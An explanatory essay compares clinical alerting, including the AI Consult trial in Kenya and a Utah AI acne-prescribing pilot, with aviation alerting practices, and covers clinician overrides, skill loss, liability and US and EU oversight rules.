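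Clinicians in the trial received no coaching or extra incentives to follow the alerts, and nobody enforced them. The first study found fewer errors once coaching began. This does not show that the lack of coaching explains why the trial found no benefit to patients, because the two studies had different main outcomes. On the outcome they shared, the quality of documented decisions, the trial's results were at least as good. Its odds ratios for a correct diagnosis and correct treatment were about 1.7, compared with about 1.3 calculated from the first study's error rates. These figures do not suggest that the tool stops working without coaching, although the panels and rating scales differed, and some of the trial's clinicians may have had coaching shortly before.

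Coaching and ranking also affect autonomy differently. A colleague who asks why a clinician left an alert in red may learn that the pop-up never appeared or that the advice was wrong. A ranking counts every alert left in red the same way, whatever the reason. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Correctly overriding those alerts would have moved a clinician down the ranking.

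Penda's clinicians kept the formal right to override any alert, and Korom and colleagues describe the rankings as positive encouragement. But when managers count and compare overrides, clinicians have a reason to follow doubtful advice, or to reword their notes until the alert disappears. By the end of the study, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red. Zero may not be the right target, because red alerts are sometimes wrong. Ranking by deciles also always places some clinicians at the bottom, however good the whole group is.

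If the panel was right that most decisions about red alerts were unjustified, leaving clinicians entirely alone could harm patients. Penda could reduce the conflict by having physicians review a sample of visits left in red and counting only the unjustified overrides. This would take more work than an automatic count, but it would let clinicians reject bad advice without harming their record.

### Newer models and deployments

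GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have far surpassed it. By July 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had doubled GPT-4o's score on HealthBench, the company's test of medical ability. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared o3 and four other models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases, but such tests don't measure how clinicians respond to alerts during a visit.

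A better model could catch more of the errors that GPT-4o marked green and give less harmful advice. It would help less with incomplete responses to red alerts, since about 92% of the advice in the trial was already acceptable. A slower model might make the tool worse, because Penda had found that fast feedback mattered more than the extra accuracy of models that take longer to reason.

Mateen told NPR that he is working to bring AI Consult to health systems in other countries. In April 2026, OpenAI launched a separate product, ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free to verified clinicians in the United States. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* reports that, in a review of 6,924 conversations before the launch, physicians rated 99.6% of its answers safe and accurate. Like Penda's own audit, that review assessed the answers, not patient outcomes.

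Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) deployed language-model support for health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* evaluates that support using physicians at the clinics and laboratory tests, so diagnoses can be checked against the patient's condition as well as the notes.

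## What carries over from aviation to medicine

AI Consult's colours resemble those in an airliner's cockpit, where red calls for immediate action, amber for attention, and green usually means that a system is normal. But AI Consult's green reflects a language model's judgement, and physicians found errors in about a third of the treatment plans that ended in green. Such differences complicate the common recommendation that hospitals design alerts as aviation does. PSNet calls the cockpit a sharp contrast to health care because cockpit designers try to give pilots only highly consequential alerts.

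### The cases side by side

| System | Limit placed on | Who set it | Soft or hard | Time to respond | Useful alerts | Main outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic conflict alert | Distance between aircraft | FAA | Soft | Seconds to minutes | At least 13–19% | Losses of separation |
| Bedside monitor | Vital signs | Manufacturer, then hospital staff | Soft | Seconds to minutes | 1–13% needed action | Nurses' response times |
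| Sepsis alert | Estimated risk | Vendor or researchers, and hospital | Soft | Hours | 12% correct | Time to antibiotics, deaths |
| Medication alert | The doctor's order | Vendor and hospital | Mostly soft | Until the patient takes the drug | About 9% in one study | Overrides |
| Infusion pump | Dose and rate | Hospital committee | Both | Before the infusion starts | 6% of soft alerts changed the entry | Medication errors |
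| Outlier detection | Departure from usual care | Learned from past records | Soft | Up to a day | 55% | Physicians' ratings of alerts |
| AI Consult | Notes, tests, diagnosis and treatment | Penda's staff | Soft | Before the patient leaves | 92% gave acceptable advice | Treatment failure within 14 days |

The percentages come from different measures, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The 92% for AI Consult is the share of red alerts whose advice a panel considered safe and appropriate, which is an easier standard to meet than whether the clinician needed the advice.

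Most conflict alerts in air traffic control give controllers no useful information, so air traffic control does not clearly do better than hospitals at limiting useless alerts. Controllers cope partly because they usually notice conflicts before the software does. A nurse with patients in several rooms cannot watch them all closely enough to do the same. A hospital that wants fewer useless alerts can therefore learn more from cockpits than from air traffic control.

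The outcomes also differ in how close they are to harm. A loss of separation between aircraft is close to the collision that a conflict alert is meant to prevent. An override or a slow response is several steps away from an injured patient, so a hospital can improve its override rate without making anyone safer.

### Warnings, cautions and advisories

The US rule on cockpit alerts in large airliners took effect in January 2011. As FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) sets out, manufacturers must rank alerts by how soon the crew has to notice and respond:

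- A warning, in red, is for conditions that the crew must notice and respond to immediately.
- A caution, in amber or yellow, is for conditions that the crew must notice immediately but can respond to later.
- An advisory, in any colour except red or green, is for conditions that the crew should know about and may have to respond to later.

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. An advisory can be a line of text in a place that pilots check from time to time. The FAA also advises that a condition the crew does not need to know about should produce no alert. For example, pilots may not need to know that one sensor has failed if several others measure the same thing.

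The cockpit categories are based on urgency, whereas hospitals usually sort medication alerts by the severity of the possible harm. A drug combination that could damage the liver over several months is severe but not urgent. Under the cockpit scheme, the alert might appear on a list for the doctor to review that afternoon instead of interrupting the order. The comparison isn't perfect, because an order is easiest to change before the doctor signs it, and by the afternoon a different doctor may be responsible for the patient.

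Boeing also restricts when an alert may interrupt. *Cockpit Warning Systems*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, describes how the Boeing 777's software holds back some non-critical alerts from the start of the takeoff roll until the aircraft reaches a safe altitude. Otherwise, a pilot might abort a takeoff at high speed because of a minor fault the crew could easily handle in the air. The software also holds back certain alerts during the approach to landing. If several dangers arise together, it plays the voice warnings in a fixed order, with wind shear first, then the ground, then other aircraft.

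To follow this example, hospital software would need to detect what the clinician is doing. An aircraft's speed and altitude indicate its phase of flight, but a doctor who opens a patient's record might be treating an emergency or checking a phone number. Holding alerts back is also risky, as the Potomac collision showed. The jet was below 900 feet, where its collision avoidance system gave no instruction to climb. The FAA advises manufacturers to document tests and analyses showing that delayed or suppressed alerts do not reduce safety. A hospital that switches off an alert could keep a similar record.

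Robert Wachter spent a day with Boeing's cockpit designers while researching *The Digital Doctor* (2015), his book on health technology. He writes that they were "flabbergasted" by the number of alerts a typical clinician receives. PSNet cites a study of primary care at the US Department of Veterans Affairs in which clinicians received more than 100 alerts a day. Wachter does not think hospitals can copy a cockpit, which he considers very different from an electronic record. He wants them to adopt Boeing's practice of designing around the user, which he found much less often among the health software vendors he interviewed.

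Ranking alerts is less helpful when many arrive together. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, US investigators suggested that Boeing had underestimated how long pilots need to diagnose a problem when they face many alerts at once, according to *Safety board*, an Associated Press report by Koenig and Krisher. A nurse could face a similar problem with a deteriorating patient if the monitor, the pump and the sepsis software all produce alerts within a few minutes.

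### Aircraft makers disagree about hard limits

Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether limits should be hard, so copying aviation would not settle the question. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an Airbus A320 on the Hudson River in 2009, explained the disagreement to Wachter. Airbus's flight software has hard limits that prevent a pilot from flying too slowly or banking too steeply. Boeing leaves the pilot in control, because avoiding a collision may occasionally require a sharper manoeuvre than such limits would allow.

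Sullenberger's own landing supports both approaches. The Airbus limits protected him from stalling while he dealt with the emergency. But just before touchdown, a software feature prevented him from raising the nose further, and the aircraft hit the water a little harder than it might have. No airline pilots had known about the feature, and the NTSB recommended that airlines teach them about it. Hospital staff likewise need to know a pump's hard limits before a patient in shock needs a dose beyond them.

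### A measurable limit

Test pilots can find an aircraft's stall speed, the speed at which its wings no longer produce enough lift. AOPA reports that a device starts shaking the control columns when the aircraft is still at least 7% above that speed. If an airliner stalls at 120 knots, the shaking begins at 128 knots or more. Stall speed changes with weight and flap position, but engineers can calculate the change.

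Nobody can test a patient to the point of failure, so hospitals start with limits that suit most patients. A heart rate limit of this kind kept a patient's monitor in San Francisco sounding an alarm for days. Limits on infusion doses are closer to aviation limits because the dose is a number and the hospital knows the usual range. AI Consult's limits are less like aviation limits because people can disagree about whether a patient's notes omit something essential.

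An alert can be based on a precise measurement and still not be useful. In intensive care at the Philadelphia children's hospital, heart rate alarms were almost always correct but almost never required action. A pilot almost always has to respond when an aircraft is close to a stall, but a child's heart rate can cross a limit because the child is crying.

### A shared standard of safe practice

All controllers in a given airspace work to the same minimum separation. That minimum is partly a convention, since aircraft slightly closer together would usually be safe, but everyone accepts it before the flight begins.

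Medicine has some standards of this kind, such as the rule that patients with arthritis take methotrexate weekly. Qualified doctors disagree about many other decisions. For example, the physicians who judged the alerts from outlier detection often disagreed about which were useful. A hospital that sets limits on such decisions will interrupt doctors who have made a defensible choice. It can instead reserve interruptions for errors that nearly everyone recognises and send more debatable comments to a list that doctors read when they have time.

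A uniform standard can also be a bad one. Pilots and controllers at Reagan National Airport accepted visual separation as normal practice, but the NTSB later found that the system had relied on it too heavily. Similarly, doctors once generally agreed on treating extra heartbeats with drugs that turned out to increase deaths.

### One body responsible for every alert

An aircraft manufacturer designs the alerting system as a whole, and the FAA approves it. In its guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to integrate new alerts into the existing system where possible, and to decide which alerts take priority if a new alert needs a separate system. It also tells them to test alerts in combination, with pilots of varied backgrounds.

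Hospitals buy monitors, pumps and record software from separate companies. *Why can't the ICU be more like a cockpit?*, from the Armstrong Institute at Johns Hopkins, argues that these systems hardly communicate with one another and that clinicians and hospitals can do little about it alone. Each system may produce a reasonable number of alerts while the total is unmanageable. If a nurse works with 10 systems and each produces one alert every half hour, the nurse receives an alert every three minutes on average.

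A hospital can give one committee authority over all its alerts, including the power to refuse new ones. The Joint Commission already requires hospitals to manage clinical alarms. But a committee cannot silence one company's monitor when another company's pump has a more urgent alert. For that, manufacturers would have to agree on common alert priorities and device connections.

Central responsibility works only if the responsible body is independent and acts on what it learns. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center cites news reports that an underfunded FAA had increasingly delegated safety certification to Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA also had access to years of data on close calls near Reagan National Airport but did not identify the collision risk.

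### A known corrective action

An alert is more useful when the operator knows what to do next. An FAA rule requires cockpit alerts to give pilots the information they need to identify the problem and determine the right action, if any. When the left engine of a 777 catches fire, the screen shows "Fire Engine L", which is also the title of the emergency checklist that the crew can open on an adjacent screen.

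Some medical alerts can come close to cockpit alerts in pointing to a clear response. A nurse alerted to a wrongly entered dose can check it against the order and correct it. Software that warns about a drug interaction could suggest a safer drug or the blood test that would make the combination acceptable. The response to a sepsis alert is less certain because the clinician first has to decide whether the patient has sepsis.

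*Comparing the Healthcare and Airline Industries*, in Sensible Medicine, describes a patient with trouble breathing who was thought to have pneumonia. The consultant who examined her thought the scan looked wrong for pneumonia and suggested a blood test for heart damage. The patient was having a heart attack, although she had never had chest pain. An alarm for low oxygen would have been correct, but her doctors would still have had the difficult task of finding the cause. They also had no equivalent of cancelling a flight, which an airline can do if something seems wrong.

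However, aviation alerts do not always specify an action. The conflict alert before the Potomac collision gave the controller no instruction to pass on to either crew, so he had to decide what to do, much like a doctor reading a sepsis alert.

### Learning whether the alert was right

Sullenberger attributes much of aviation's safety to formal accident investigations, which identify causes and recommend changes to design, training and procedures. Fatal accidents are too rare to provide most of the evidence, so the industry also needs reports of close calls. By 2007, US airlines had about one fatal accident for every 4.5 million domestic departures, according to Wachter (2007), in *Look at How Safe [Fill in the Blank] Is*.

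Hospitals copied aviation's advice to "report everything", and Wachter now thinks this was a mistake. Aviation is so safe that the number of reports is manageable, but hospitals overwhelmed their reporting systems with events that nobody could act on. This is much like setting an alert threshold too low, except that the useless signals go to the safety office instead of the doctor.

Radar recordings can show within minutes whether two aircraft lost separation. A doctor who overrides an alert may never learn whether the patient had a bleed two weeks later, and the alert's designers usually learn only that the doctor clicked "override". Hospitals could link a sample of overrides to later test results and admissions, then send the findings to the doctors and the people who maintain the alert.

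### The case for flight rules in medicine

Lewis (2011) describes 15 aviation safety practices that might be useful in health care, some of which hospitals had already adopted, and advises caution in transferring them. In *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), Ong, Merle and colleagues, three of whom work in Lufthansa's flight safety department, argue that medicine can adopt AI without repeating mistakes that aviation made when it introduced automation.

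Ong and colleagues' main concern is that people lose skills and awareness when a machine does most of the work. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic system to control their speed without realising they had set it up incorrectly, and the aircraft crashed in San Francisco. Ong and colleagues also cite a study of doctors who regularly used AI to find adenomas, growths that can become bowel cancer. When the doctors worked without the AI, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before they started using it. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the decline.

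Ong and colleagues propose that clinicians regularly practise without AI, learn basic skills before they use it, and train in simulations where it fails. They also suggest unannounced breaks from AI to test whether staff can manage without it. Airline pilots in the European Union spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. Hospitals run comparable exercises in some specialties, but seldom on a regular schedule.

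Systems that alert clinicians only at a limit should cause less loss of skill, because the clinician still makes each decision first. In Kenya, clinicians with AI Consult triggered fewer initial red alerts over time, which may mean they were learning. But clinicians might also check less carefully because they expect the software to catch any mistake. A hospital could test this by turning the alerts off without notice and comparing error rates with and without them. It would need another check for serious errors while the alerts were off.

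Aviation also sets limits on the automation itself. For example, pilots must not use an automatic landing system when the crosswind exceeds the system's permitted maximum. Ong and colleagues consider it an open question whether engineers can confine generative AI to such clear limits. A hospital could instead restrict the tasks staff use it for.

### Patients who vary and choose

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that aircraft, unlike patients, are standardised, and that aviation has stronger central oversight. They present aviation as a source of principles rather than a blueprint. Some doctors reject aviation even as a source of principles. *Why "Be More Like Pilots" Just Doesn't Fly in Emergency Medicine*, published in EP Monthly, is by a physician and Air Force officer who threw down a book on the subject after a few pages because it missed much of what makes emergency medicine unique.

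Differences among patients are a reason to adjust limits, but not necessarily to abandon them. A maximum dose can depend on weight and kidney function, much as a stall warning depends on the aircraft's condition. This works when the software has the relevant information. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe how an algorithm might classify a patient as fit to go home for physical therapy even though the patient cannot climb the stairs to the apartment. Adjusting for age or diagnosis would not correct this error if the record did not include the stairs.

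A more fundamental difference is that patients have the right to choose which medical risks to take, while airline passengers do not decide how far apart aircraft should fly. Suppose a woman who is dying of cancer wants enough morphine to relieve her pain, even if it slows her breathing. An alarm for a low breathing rate would go off as designed, but the goal of her care is pain relief. The hospital should let her doctor change the alarm limit after discussing it with her, and record the reason so that the next nurse understands it.

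### Liability for accepting or overriding advice

A clinician who keeps the final decision may also take the blame if it is wrong. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) examines systems that make recommendations clinicians can accept or replace. A doctor may not know that a diabetes program is less accurate for some ethnic groups, but guidance from the National Health Service in England leaves the doctor with the final decision and possible legal responsibility. The paper compares the doctor to a heat sink, the part of a machine that absorbs unwanted heat.

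English law encourages patients to sue the clinician. A patient who sues the software company has to identify and prove a defect, which is expensive when nobody can fully explain how the program reached its answer. Software supplied without hardware also appears to fall outside the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the main product liability law. The clinician's employer usually pays, but only if the court finds that the clinician was negligent. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, but it does not apply in England.

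Letting clinicians act first within agreed limits relieves part of this burden. In the many cases without an alert, they use their own judgement and don't have to justify departing from a recommendation. But Lawton and colleagues point out that deciding first and then checking the AI's answer solves the problem only when the clinician and the AI agree. When they disagree, an alert appears, and the clinician again has to choose between their own judgement and a program they may not understand. If the program misses an error, the clinician is still responsible for it.

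A logged override could make the clinician's legal position worse. If a doctor overrides 90 of 100 alerts and one of those 90 patients comes to harm, that patient's record will show a specific warning and the doctor's dismissal of it, but not the other 89 overrides, which would help explain why dismissing that kind of alert was usually reasonable. To reduce this legal risk, the doctor may follow poor advice or order unnecessary tests.

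The log can also protect the doctor if it contains a specific reason, such as "has taken both drugs for two years without bleeding". A menu choice like "Will monitor" is much weaker evidence of judgement. Hospitals could store the alert's positive predictive value alongside the override, so that reviewers would know how often such alerts were right. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give that figure.

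Agreed limits at least make it possible to tell who made which decision. If a pump's library permits a dose that no patient should receive, the committee that approved the library shares responsibility with the nurse. Lawton and colleagues note that patients may have a claim against the hospital, for instance over poor training, but such claims are harder to establish than claims against a clinician. *Safety III* (2026), a paper on safety engineering, makes the related criticism that hospitals have concentrated their safety efforts on doctors and nurses with limited control over the system.

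Lawton and colleagues prefer software that informs a discussion instead of recommending an answer. For a patient with diabetes, the software might predict blood test results and the risk of a heart attack under each treatment. An alert could similarly give the estimated risk of bleeding with and without a second drug. The doctor and patient could then decide whether the risk was worth taking, and the doctor could record a better reason than "override".

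### What US and European rules require

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The exemption covers software that supports a health professional's decision without analysing medical images or signals. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

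FDA's current guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), replaced a 2022 version. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for time-critical decisions generally does not qualify, because the clinician has too little time to review the basis for its output. A simple drug interaction alert is therefore more likely to be exempt than an alarm for a patient who may die within minutes.

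The requirement for independent review is hard to meet with complex models. Saleem and colleagues argue that a doctor can work through a traditional risk score by hand but cannot reconstruct a calculation that combines hundreds of features. Explaining such a model may increase the doctor's confidence without making the answer more accurate. Lawton and colleagues note that support tools reach the market faster and more cheaply than diagnostic ones, so the exemption also gives companies a reason to leave the final decision to the clinician, which can add to the liability problem.

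Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. AI that is a medical device counts as high-risk if it needs assessment by an outside body, as much diagnostic and treatment software does.

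The Act became law in 2024 but gave makers of such devices until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the oversight rule does not yet bind them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the deadline to as late as 2 August 2028. When the rule does apply, an override button alone will be a weak safeguard if clinicians lack time to assess the advice or fear the consequences of rejecting it.

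### An AI that prescribes from a short list

A pilot programme in Utah reverses the roles, so that software acts within limits and doctors check it. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, a hard limit much like the maximum crosswind for an automatic landing.

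Oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after they are made. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

Acne treatment meets several of the conditions that make aviation's methods easier to transfer. The permitted treatments are easy to specify, few decisions are urgent, and a poor choice of cream will rarely cause serious harm. However, a list of permitted treatments cannot prevent a wrong diagnosis. If the AI mistakes another skin disease for acne, every treatment on the list may be wrong.

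The staged reviews are good at finding common errors but not rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake in one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients will be affected. If physicians then check 20 prescriptions a week, they will need 50 weeks on average to find one. They could find problems sooner by also reviewing every patient who reports that their skin has worsened.

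The programme may also test the law on liability. In the first stage, a physician who approves a bad prescription could take the blame, as in the systems that Lawton and colleagues criticise. Later, the AI will prescribe before any physician has seen the decision. Lawton and colleagues expect such autonomous systems to raise legal questions that courts have so far been able to avoid because a clinician was involved.
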